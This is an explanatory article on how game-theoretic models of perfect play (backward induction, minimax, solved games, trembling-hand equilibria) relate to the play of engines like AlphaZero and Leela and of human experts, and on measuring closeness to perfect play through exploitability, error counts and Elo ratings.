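# When models of perfect play predict what learned players and human experts do

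## Games, perfect play and players that learn

In game theory, a player plays perfectly by never making a value-losing mistake, which is a move that worsens the result the player could have secured, such as one that turns a won position into a drawn one. The idea fits two-player board games such as chess, checkers and Go especially well, because every position in them has a definite result under perfect play, and a computer can work out that result if the game is small enough. Chess engines, Go programs that learn by playing against themselves and human grandmasters are all very strong, but they all make mistakes, so a theorem about perfect play may not hold for them.

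In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced a computer proof that checkers is a draw. They had an explicit strategy that never loses, whichever colour it plays. The proof does not settle whether a grandmaster playing from the starting position will hold the draw, because that depends on whether she finds the necessary moves at the board. Schaeffer and colleagues rank Marion Tinsley as the greatest player in the game's history and report that he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, but they note that he did occasionally make "losing oversights".

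People have confused strong play with perfect play before. In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) distinguished three levels of solving the game. Checkers was solved "publicly" in 1962, when Arthur Samuel's program beat a self-proclaimed master and caused a sensation. It was solved "practically" once the program Chinook became the best player in the world. When Schaeffer and Lake wrote, it had not yet been solved "provably", which would require accounting for all of its roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

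### Game trees and backward induction

A game tree shows every way a game can go. It starts at the initial position, has a branch for each legal move, and ends in final positions. Each final position has a payoff, a number for what the result is worth, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so one number per final position is enough.

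Here is a tree small enough to work by hand. White moves first, Black replies, and in one line White moves again.

| White's first move | Black's reply | White's second move | Payoff to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | a | (game over) | +1 |
| left | b | (game over) | −1 |
| right | c | (game over) | 0 |
| right | d | e | +1 |
| right | d | f | 0 |

Backward induction starts with the last decision. After *d*, White chooses between +1 and 0 and takes +1, so *d* is worth +1 to White. One step earlier, after *right*, Black chooses between *c*, which is worth 0 to White, and *d*. Black wants White's payoff to be low and picks *c*, so *right* is worth 0. After *left*, Black picks *b*, so *left* is worth −1. White therefore goes right. The value of the game, the payoff each side can secure against any opponent, is 0.

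Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the whole procedure as one rule. If position *p* is final, its value V(p) is the payoff. Otherwise

V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p·m),

where p·m is the position after move *m*. The minus sign is there because each value is from the viewpoint of the side to move, and the sides alternate.

Because the rule applies to every position of a finite game without chance or hidden information, every such game has a value. Textbooks credit this result to Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. The theorem named after him says that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Schwalbe and Walker, in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that most modern statements of the theorem match only part of what Zermelo did, and that Kőnig and Kalmár considerably generalised his approach.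 Nobody has yet shown which of the three cases is true of chess.

The small tree also shows that a minimax strategy, which secures at least the value of the game, can fall short of perfect play. Suppose White plays *right* and plans to answer *d* with *f*. This is a minimax strategy because it guarantees White at least a draw against every opponent. It is not perfect play, because White could have won after *d* and *f* gives up that win. Perfect play also requires White to preserve any better result that an opponent's mistake makes available.

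*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that looks up the value of each position and always moves to the best one. In games where positions can recur, such a program can circle among won positions forever, failing to win even though it never makes a value-losing mistake. The usual remedy is to store the number of moves to the win as well. That number can be large. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a ten-piece checkers position in which the forced win takes 279 single moves.

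### The minimax theorem

Backward induction starts from the last move, so it cannot be applied to rock-paper-scissors, where neither player moves last. A player who settles on one throw can guarantee a payoff of only −1, since an opponent who guesses it wins. An opponent who settles on one throw can only hold the first player to +1 or less, so fixed throws leave a gap between the two guarantees.

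Random choice closes it. A player who throws rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each wins, draws and loses equally often whatever the opponent does, for an average payoff of 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar holds for every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many options. Once players may randomise, the most that one can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them:

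max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

Here *x* is the first player's strategy, *y* is the second player's, and *u* is the average payoff to the first player. Either strategy may involve chance. The number on both sides is the value of the game. One can compute how much a player stands to lose by departing from the minimax strategy. Someone who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses on average a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always throws paper. Researchers call that shortfall the strategy's exploitability.

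One reason to play minimax is that it guarantees a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The essay *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* gives another. Suppose Alice believes that Bob will have accurate beliefs about whatever strategy she adopts and will respond as well as he can. Then no strategy can bring her more than the value of the game, because Bob can always play his own minimax strategy. Her minimax strategy brings her at least that value, so it is at least as good as any other.

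The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the belief about Bob. If Bob throws rock every time and will keep doing so, Alice averages zero points a round with the one-third mixture and one point a round with paper. Her minimax strategy is still safe, but it is no longer her best choice.

### Nash equilibrium and games that are not zero-sum

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by doing so. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies, and they all have the same payoff. Each player can therefore compute a minimax strategy without knowing the other's, and it guarantees them at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent.

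None of that holds in general when the players' interests are not directly opposed. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions as a game that is not zero-sum. Two suspects can each stay silent or confess. Each shortens their own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess. Both then serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

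There can also be several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are fine if both keep left or both keep right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide, even though each is following a strategy from one of the equilibria. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* points out that its argument doesn't apply here either, because the other player is no longer generally trying to minimise one's reward. The same is true of games with three or more players.

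### What it means to solve a game

Allis found no agreement on what "solved" meant and set down three definitions, which the field still uses.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has determined the value of the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. The usual example is Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must have a winning strategy. Nobody knows what that strategy is for large boards.

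A game is weakly solved when there is also a strategy for both players that obtains at least the game's value from the starting position. It is strongly solved when there is a strategy that obtains the value of every legal position. Allis requires in both cases that the strategy run on reasonable resources, which he takes to mean a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes a move. Without this requirement, chess would already count as weakly solved, since searching the whole game tree is a strategy.

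The checkers result is a weak solution, which leaves most positions without an exact value. Schaeffer and colleagues computed exact values for all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with ten pieces or fewer, and they estimate that the search forward from the start examined about 10¹⁴ more. Together these are less than one in three million of the game's positions. The proof did not require exact values for the rest, because good play by one side avoids them or because a bound on their value was enough.

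Even near the start of the game, the proof gives only bounds for some positions. Tournament players begin from a randomly chosen sequence of three single moves, of which there are roughly 300. The proof needed only 19 of these openings, and for 11 of them it established only that Black can do no better than a draw, so some might be losses for Black. The stored proof also doesn't always include a way to win after the opponent blunders, because the draw result doesn't require one.

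Allis also points out that if the value of a game is a win for one side, a program that has weakly solved it may show no skill at all when it plays the other side. That side loses under perfect play, so any move is consistent with the solution.

Takizawa proposes an intermediate definition. A game is *semi-strongly* solved when exact values are known for every position that can arise while at least one player plays optimally, along with a best move wherever that player is to move. A program with such a solution never misses a win that an opponent's mistake makes possible, and positions that can arise only if both players err need not be evaluated. Leaving those positions out can make a solution feasible. Takizawa semi-strongly solved Othello on a 6 × 6 board, whereas an attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after more than four trillion. Even a strong solution guarantees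 only the value. The study of nine men's morris uses the term *ultra-strong* for a strategy that also improves the chances of getting more than the value against a fallible opponent.

### How learned players and human experts approximate perfect play

A solving program and a playing program can share most of their code. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims to have weakly solved the full 8 × 8 game and shown that perfect play leads to a draw. The resulting player looks up stored results while more than 36 squares are empty, then hands over to Edax, an existing Othello engine, which searches to the end of the game. Edax is among the strongest Othello programs at ten seconds a move, and it plays perfectly when it has time to finish the search.

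AlphaZero, the best-known learned player, finishes the search only near the end of a game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of the final result. The search then plays out many short lines from the current position, at each step favouring moves that it has tried seldom, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to high estimates so far. Each move's share of the tries from the current position becomes its probability in a second set, **π**, so the moves tried most often rank highest. Training starts from random settings and uses only games the program plays against itself (self-play). After each game the training procedure adjusts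 the network to bring *v* closer to the actual result *z* and **p** closer to **π**, by reducing the loss (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p**, plus a small penalty on large weights. The better network improves the search, which then produces better games to learn from.

AlphaZero's search differs from backward induction in several ways, most obviously in how few positions it examines. At 80,000 positions a second and one minute a move, it examined about five million chess positions per move, out of a total that Schaeffer and colleagues put between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. Its opponent Stockfish, a conventional engine, examined 70 million a second, which is also far too few to cover the game.

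How a program chooses what to skip also matters. The checkers proof skipped only positions that provably made no difference. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that generations of researchers grew up with the rule that a program must try every move, since a harmless-looking move may lead to a deep attack. AlphaZero's kind of search samples moves and misses some by design. Stockfish also breaks the rule by making cuts based on rules of thumb in addition to those that are provably safe.

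The value estimate predicts how a game between copies of the program will end, which may differ from how a game between perfect players would end. The search also averages the estimates below a move, whereas backward induction uses the value of the best reply. In the small tree above, a search that had tried *a* and *b* once each would score *left* at 0, although *left* loses. If the search continued, it would try *b* more often and the average would fall.

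The match results in the same paper give a minimum for the number of errors. AlphaZero played 100 games of Go against an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, and won 60. It won 31 and lost 19 as White, and won 29 and lost 21 as Black. No game was drawn, and under rules that exclude draws, one colour must have a forced win from the start. The side with the forced win lost 48 of the 100 games if that side is White, and 52 if it is Black. In about half the games, then, a superhuman program made at least one error that lost a theoretically won position.

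Human experts examine still less of the tree. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, reports that chess and Go masters say they consider far fewer moves than programs do and look less far ahead. They make up for it with knowledge. A chess grandmaster keeps about a dozen well-practised openings and has memorised many endgames whose exact results are known, so she may play some endings perfectly and rely on judgement before that. Similarly, Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, usually searched six to eight moves ahead but switched to a database of exact endings once about five pieces remained. Allis reported tournament positions in which a program would have needed to look 60 single moves ahead to match what human players knew.

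## What a model of perfect play predicts, and what it leaves open

A model of perfect play can predict the result of a game, the average payoff over many games, the exact move a player will choose, how often the player will choose each move, or an outcome the player will avoid. Some of these predictions need stronger assumptions than others, even when the players are perfect.

| Forecast | Example | What it assumes |
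|---|---|---|
| Result | A game of tic-tac-toe ends in a draw | Both players play perfectly |
| Average payoff | Rock-paper-scissors averages 0 points a round | Both players use minimax strategies |
| Exact move | The reply to a corner opening in tic-tac-toe is the centre | The player plays perfectly, and only one move keeps the value |
| Frequency of moves | A player throws rock one third of the time | The player uses a minimax strategy, and there is only one |
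| Outcome avoided | A player does not lose at tic-tac-toe | That player plays perfectly |

Predicting that a player will avoid an outcome requires the fewest assumptions, because the prediction doesn't depend on how the opponent plays. An average payoff is harder to predict. If only one player uses a minimax strategy, the theory gives a lower bound on that player's average payoff but no upper bound below the largest payoff in the game.

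How often a player will make each move is even harder to predict. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) points out that even a two-player zero-sum game can have several Nash equilibria, and a player must pick one. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw, "stone", with the same payoffs as rock. A minimax player would throw rock or stone one third of the time in total, but could split that third in any way. Even in the ordinary game, every throw does equally well against an opponent who plays each throw one third of the time, so a player facing that opponent has a reason to mix her own throws only if the opponent might notice a bias and exploit it.

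### One position with several perfect moves

In tic-tac-toe, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw after any of the nine first moves, which symmetry reduces to three: a corner, an edge or the centre. A model of perfect play therefore predicts the result but not the opening move.

The openings differ in how easily the opponent can go wrong. After a corner opening, only one of the eight replies, the centre, keeps the game a draw. After a centre opening, the four corners are safe replies and the four edges lose. An edge opening also leaves four safe replies. An opponent who replies at random therefore makes a losing mistake seven times in eight after a corner opening, and half the time after the other two.

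The encyclopedia article *Tic tac toe* notes that this might suggest the corner is best, but mentions a study that favours the centre when the players are imperfect. Either recommendation can be right, depending on which mistakes the opponent tends to make, and those can't be worked out from the value of the position. For example, someone who always takes the centre when it is free answers the corner opening correctly every time, but may still go wrong after a centre opening.

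### Vingean uncertainty

An observer may be unable to predict a move because several moves are equally good or, more familiarly, because she is a weaker player than the one she is watching. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, calls the second kind of uncertainty *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who gave up on a story about a character with superhuman intelligence.

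Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have foreseen its moves by intuition. They still knew it would choose moves that tended to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

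Arbital then compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. At each turn an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but her forecast of the result is very different. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it has probably found an advantage she missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that the random draw produced a bad one. Her belief about the result therefore includes information that is missing from her move-by-move probabilities. Arbital notes that this is possible only because she lacks the computing power to work out what her beliefs about each position imply for the whole game.

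Arbital ignores ties between moves because Deep Blue scored positions so finely that two scores would seldom be exactly equal. That is reasonable for Deep Blue, but not for a perfect player that knows only whether each position is won, drawn or lost, since many moves then have the same value. Arbital also allows that the uncertainty may disappear in a very simple, closed game where people already know the best play. In tic-tac-toe it mostly does, but even someone who knows the game completely can't predict whether a perfect player will open in a corner or on an edge.

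None of this requires the stronger player to be perfect. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would predict the same move for either man in any position. For him, believing that Kasparov is the better player means giving a higher probability to a Kasparov win. Kasparov makes mistakes, but the forecast only requires him to make fewer, or less serious, ones than Mr. G.

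So the forecast weakens as the opponent gets stronger. In AlphaZero's Go match with AlphaGo Zero, an observer who knew that AlphaZero was superhuman and trying to win could have predicted little about any one game. Even a perfect chess player may well fail to beat a very strong one if chess is a draw under perfect play.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that one can also predict where a pinball will end up without predicting its bounces, yet gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replied that an observer can work out that the ball reaches the bottom from the probabilities of its individual bounces. To predict that Kasparov will win, she needs to know that he is trying to win, in addition to her probabilities for his individual moves. The reply seems right, so the forecast depends on the player's goal and on his having enough skill to reach it against this particular opponent.

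### Perfect players with different results

Minimax is even less informative about how much a player will win from opponents who make mistakes. Suppose White has three moves in a drawn position: a quiet move, a testing move and a gamble. Black has ten replies to each, and every reply settles the game. After the quiet move, all ten replies draw. After the testing move, five draw and five lose for Black. After the gamble, nine lose for Black and one wins. With a win worth 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0, White's average scores are as follows.

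| How White chooses | White's move | Score against random replies | Score against perfect replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among value-keeping moves | quiet or testing, equally often | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| By the opponent's chances to err, among value-keeping moves | testing | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| By expected score against random replies | gamble | 0.9 | 0 |

The players in the first two rows play perfectly. The player in the last row deliberately makes a value-losing mistake, and scores best against the weak opponent and worst against the perfect one.

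Chess presumably has players of all these kinds. No complete tablebase exists for all 32 pieces. If one did, and the starting position were a draw, a program that chose at random among the drawing moves would be as likely to open with a pointless push of a rook's pawn as with a standard central move. It would probably drift into a worse position, because a player with some advantage can make many poor moves without losing. As it came closer to losing, fewer drawing moves would remain, but it would always play one of them. It would never lose, but it would probably draw almost every game against Stockfish.

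A rule that the program must win as fast as possible would change little, since it applies only once the opponent has blundered. Letting Stockfish choose among the drawing moves would help more. The program would still play perfectly, but it would press its opponents and presumably win more games. A program tuned to a known opponent could even play a losing move that this opponent won't punish.

### Epsilon-chess

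One can also break ties by building mistakes into the rules, which doesn't require studying any particular opponent. In *epsilon-chess*, each intended move has a small probability ε, say one in 100,000, of being replaced by a random legal move. Backward induction on this modified game produces a strategy that can be used in ordinary chess.

If Black replies perfectly in the position above except for such slips, the quiet move scores 0.5 on average, the testing move 0.5 + 0.25ε, and the gamble 0.9ε. Even a small chance of error therefore breaks the tie between the quiet and testing moves. The testing move is then best until ε reaches about 0.77, above which the gamble is better.

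Game theorists have studied play after mistakes since Reinhard Selten introduced the "trembling hand". *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) describes the standard construction. Every player must give each available action a probability of at least ε, and the theorist finds the equilibria of this restricted game and follows them as ε shrinks to zero. The limit is still a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but it also prescribes sensible play after a mistake, which an ordinary equilibrium need not do.

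The best strategy can depend on whose mistakes the model includes. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, uses a game in which a player can stop at once and receive 1, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. Stopping and continuing are equally good if the player never makes mistakes, but a player who might choose 0 by mistake should stop. Farina and Sandholm propose a version for machines in which only the opponent makes mistakes. They report that in experiments on standard test games and a poker endgame, it tended to do better against imperfect opponents than an ordinary equilibrium strategy did.

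It also matters which mistakes are likely. In epsilon-chess, giving away a queen is no less likely than a subtle misjudgement. "Proper" equilibria, which Roger Myerson introduced, make worse errors much rarer. In Ganzfried's construction, three moves of strictly decreasing value receive probabilities in the ratio 1 : ε : ε². In *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) showed that when a game has no hidden information, backward induction finds one kind of proper equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the game tree, but the tree for chess is far too large for this.

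Ganzfried lists nine such refinements for two-player zero-sum games and notes that their requirements can conflict. Each amounts to a different assumption about errors, not an observation of the errors people make.

### Winning from a lost position

Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, are built to play odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. According to posts in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the developers optimised these versions against a model of human play, a bot that imitates a master or grandmaster.

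A player who starts without a queen is almost certainly lost against perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If every move loses, all moves have the same value in theory, so the theory cannot distinguish good play from bad. Results against people still vary a great deal. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman cites a survey of games that Leela played without a queen in March and April 2025, with three minutes a side and two seconds added per move. To break even, opponents needed a blitz rating on the chess website Lichess of about 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black.

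In a later challenge with a smaller handicap, Leela played White and gave up its queen in return for one of Black's knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong titled players, mostly international masters, at about three minutes a side. The organisers then added a second per move, and strong titled players played more than 400 games at that speed. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, after a losing first day. The runner-up lost 25 to 32. Leela often steered games into closed positions, where its opponents struggled to use their extra material. Opponents who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

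Short time limits account for part of this. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each minute added to the time limit. The challenge shows that a position can be hopeless against a perfect opponent but favourable against a grandmaster with little time. It doesn't show how strong players would do with hours to think.

### A ceiling on the rating of perfect play

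Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a difference of *D* points corresponds to an expected score for the weaker player of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The rules of chess alone set only a very loose upper limit on a perfect player's rating. If chess is a draw, a player who moves at random has some chance of choosing a drawing move every time. With 35 legal moves a turn and 40 turns, that chance is at least (1/35)^40, which puts perfect play at most about 25,000 rating points above random play.

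Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, gets a much tighter limit by starting from a strong engine. His University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), call a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, setting its expected score E to ¼ gives 10^(D/400) = 3, so the rating gap D is 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191. Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that no player can have a rating above the 3800s. "Every possible opponent" includes programs tuned to beat Stockfish, so the limit applies to them as well as to perfect players.

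The arithmetic is sound, but Regan calls the premise only plausible, and only for an engine that has two hours a game plus 30 seconds a move and randomises its play a little. Without the randomisation, an opponent who knew the program could steer towards positions that it misplays. Matches against existing engines can't confirm a claim about every possible opponent. The limit also depends heavily on the 25% figure. If some opponent could hold Stockfish to a 10% score, the gap would be 382 points, and at 1% it would be 798.

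Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, reaches a similar figure with a different argument. He claims that chess is a draw under perfect play and that a player rated around 4000 could always at least draw, so nobody could beat it. The claim that chess is a draw is widely believed but unproven. It would explain why ratings have a ceiling but not how high that ceiling is, and the figure of 4000 is Friedel's own estimate.

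Even if the rating ceiling were correct, not every perfect player would reach it, because ratings depend on the opponents a player has met. The program that picks drawing moves at random might draw nearly all its games against strong engines. It would then score about 50%, so its rating would end up close to the engines' average rating.

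## How closeness to perfect play is measured

A player's rating is based on her results against the opponents she has faced. Exploitability measures how badly she would do against the opponent best able to beat her. Where an oracle exists (a solver or database that gives the exact value of a position), researchers can also count her mistakes directly. A player can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

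### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy *x* is

v − min over y of u(x, y),

where *v* is the value of the game to the player using *x*, and *u* is her average payoff when the opponent uses *y*. The *y* that achieves the minimum is a best response to *x*.

Suppose a player throws rock with probability 0.4, and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who always throws paper beats her rock and loses to her scissors, earning 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round on average. Always throwing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always throwing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A mixture of throws earns a weighted average of these numbers, so no opponent can average more than 0.1 a round against her, even knowing her exact probabilities. Since the value of the game is 0, her exploitability is 0.1 a round.

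Published figures should be compared with care, because authors combine the two players' shortfalls in different ways. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum "NashConv" and half of it "exploitability". *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) also takes the average. If both players in rock-paper-scissors throw 0.4/0.3/0.3, the sum is 0.2 and the average is 0.1. If only one does and the other plays each move equally often, the sum is 0.1 and the average is 0.05, although the biased player still stands to lose 0.1. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) averages over *n* players and notes that when the average is ε, one player could still gain as much as *n*ε by changing strategy.

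Researchers can compute the sum even for a game whose value nobody knows, provided they can compute the best responses. The game's value to one player is minus its value to the other, so *v* cancels and the sum equals the combined winnings of the two best responses.

A strategy can have zero exploitability without being perfect. White's plan to answer *d* with *f* in the earlier game tree is an example. Low exploitability doesn't imply large winnings either. Timbers and colleagues computed a strategy for Leduc poker, a very small poker game, with an exploitability of about 0.00001. Against a weak trained agent, it won 30% of what a best response would have won. In liar's dice, a bluffing game, a strategy computed in the same way won 87% of what a best response would have won.

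In chess and Go, exploitability is often too coarse a measure to be useful. If a chess program always makes the same move in the same position and some sequence of moves beats it, a best response plays that sequence every time and wins every game. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong program with one such weakness is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

### Small losses and large distances

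Players in an ε-equilibrium can gain little by changing strategy, but they may still play quite differently from how they would in an exact equilibrium.

Suppose a player chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.99, and her opponent has no choice to make. Her only optimal strategy is always to take the first action. If she always takes the second, she loses 0.01, so this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. But her action probabilities are as far from optimal as possible, so a forecast that assumes optimal play would be off by only 0.01 on her payoff and wrong about her action every time.

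A smaller ε would fix the problem in this game. If she takes the worse action with probability *p*, she loses 0.01p, so a loss of at most 0.001 means that *p* is at most 0.1. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, show that in every two-player game, for any distance δ, some ε is small enough that every ε-equilibrium lies within δ of an exact equilibrium. The ε required depends on the game, and the number of digits needed to write it down can grow with the game's size, so the result is little help with a game as large as chess.

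With three or more players, the two notions can differ much more. Etessami and Yannakakis construct games with a single equilibrium in which an ε-equilibrium can give some action a probability that differs from its equilibrium probability by almost 1, even when ε is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. They compare this to a physical system that is almost in balance but far from its resting point.

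Estimates of position values have the same weakness. Etessami and Yannakakis discuss simple stochastic games, in which two players and chance choose moves on a graph until play reaches a final node (Yannakakis, 2008, *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*). Values that almost satisfy the equations of backward induction in these games are easy to find, but they may be far from the true values. For example, in a line of 100 forced moves that ends in a loss for White, White's chance of winning is 0 throughout. A program might estimate it at 1 before the first move, 0.99 before the second, and so on down to 0 at the end. Each estimate is within 0.01 of the next, but the first is off by 1, the largest possible error.

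### Counting mistakes against an oracle

A researcher can use an oracle to grade each of a player's moves, but must first decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose a player in a won position has four legal moves. Three of them win, in 5, 9 and 30 moves, and the fourth draws. Only the drawing move is a mistake under the definition of perfect play, but a stricter standard would also count the two slower wins as mistakes.

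The stricter rule can fail a player who makes no value-losing mistakes. For example, someone who always takes the nine-move win agrees with the oracle 0% of the time but wins every game. The looser rule fits the definition of perfect play better, but it gives full marks to a program that circles among won positions forever without winning. A researcher who uses it should also check that the player finishes won games.

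The score also depends on which positions are included. No move can lose value in a lost position, and in many quiet positions every legal move keeps the value, so including these positions raises everyone's score. The error rate on *critical* moves, meaning moves in positions where at least one legal option would lose value, is more informative. Even then, the same rate can mean different things, because some positions have far fewer safe moves than others, as the tic-tac-toe openings did.

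Small error rates add up over a game. If a player makes a value-losing mistake on each critical move with probability *p*, independently of earlier moves, the chance of making no such mistake in *n* critical moves is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of a mistake on each critical move | No mistake in 40 critical moves | No mistake in 100 critical moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% |

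A player who finds the right move 99% of the time makes at least one value-losing mistake in a third of games with 40 critical moves. To play 90% of such games without a mistake, she would need an error rate of about 0.26%.

Real mistakes may not be spread so evenly. A player could also average 1% by getting every critical move wrong in one game out of a hundred and none wrong in the rest. Fewer of her games would then contain mistakes, but an opponent who works out what triggers them may be able to trigger them in every game.

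For this reason, an error rate measured on a sample of positions doesn't limit exploitability, but a cap on the error rate in every reachable position does. Suppose a player has at most a 1% chance of making a mistake in any position an opponent could reach, and no game has more than 40 critical moves. Even a best response then wins at most 33% of games from a drawn starting position. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the player's exploitability is at most 0.33.

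### Ratings and cycles

Elo ratings can be calculated without knowing what perfect play is, so people use them for games that nobody has solved. But the Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a 2021 paper on Hex, fixes the scale by giving a rating of 0 to MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Every other rating then measures distance from perfect play. A program rated −100, for example, should score about 36% against MoHex.

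Elo also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each player wins half of their games, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even match between any two of them even though one always beats the other. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes Elo as having no predictive power in such games.

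*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that near-identical entrants distort Elo ratings. Suppose a fourth player, D, joins the three-player cycle, plays exactly like C, and splits their games with C evenly. If everyone meets everyone else equally often, B now beats two of three opponents, while A loses to two of three. Fitting Elo ratings to these results puts B about 183 points above A and predicts that B will beat A 74% of the time, even though A still beats B every time.

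Elo can fail even without cycles. If A scores 60% against B and B scores 60% against C, the formula requires A to score about 69% against C, but the rules of a game don't guarantee this. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* that real games are largely transitive without being additive in this way.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose two fixes. The first, multidimensional Elo, gives each player several numbers besides a rating. These combine into a bonus or penalty against each opponent, so the system can represent a cycle. The second, Nash averaging, treats the table of results as a game in which each side picks a player and receives that player's average result against the other side's pick. The most evenly spread equilibrium of this game gives the players' weights. In the example with the copy, A and B each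 get a weight of one third, and C and D share the remaining third, so adding D no longer favours B. Both methods still compare players only with others in the table, so a group of weak players can get sensible weights even if none of them is close to perfect play.

How much this matters for strong players depends on whether cycles persist at high skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that they mostly don't. It represents a game as a shape whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling at that level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, widest at middling skill, and narrow again near perfect play.

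*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves that many games have a wide part, where many strategies beat one another in cycles. In the proof, two players share a table that lists who should beat whom. Each uses the early moves to signal an identity, reads the other's signal, and then plays out the result in the table. If each can send *n* bits of information while either result is still possible, then 2ⁿ strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one cycle through all of them. In Go, each player can fill half of the board with 180 stones, and the order of placement carries about 1,000 bits. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

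Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show whether strong players form cycles. The evidence for a narrow top comes from experiments. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 players, mostly by running tree-search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. They found the equilibrium of the table of results between these players, set aside every player that had a positive weight in it, and repeated the procedure with the rest. Each group set aside is a "Nash cluster", and a large cluster indicates a lot of cycling. In all the real games they tested, the clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top, but the strongest cluster in 3 × 3 Go still contained more than one strategy.

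The samples were tiny compared with the number of possible strategies. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies that involve no randomness. In addition, none of the search programs sampled for the board games was trained to beat one particular opponent, and that kind of player is the most likely to complete a cycle near the top.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023), which studied xiangqi, or Chinese chess, later found a similar shape in records of real games. Both counted the three-player cycles that include each player. In xiangqi, these cycles were most common among players who won between 40% and 60% of the time.

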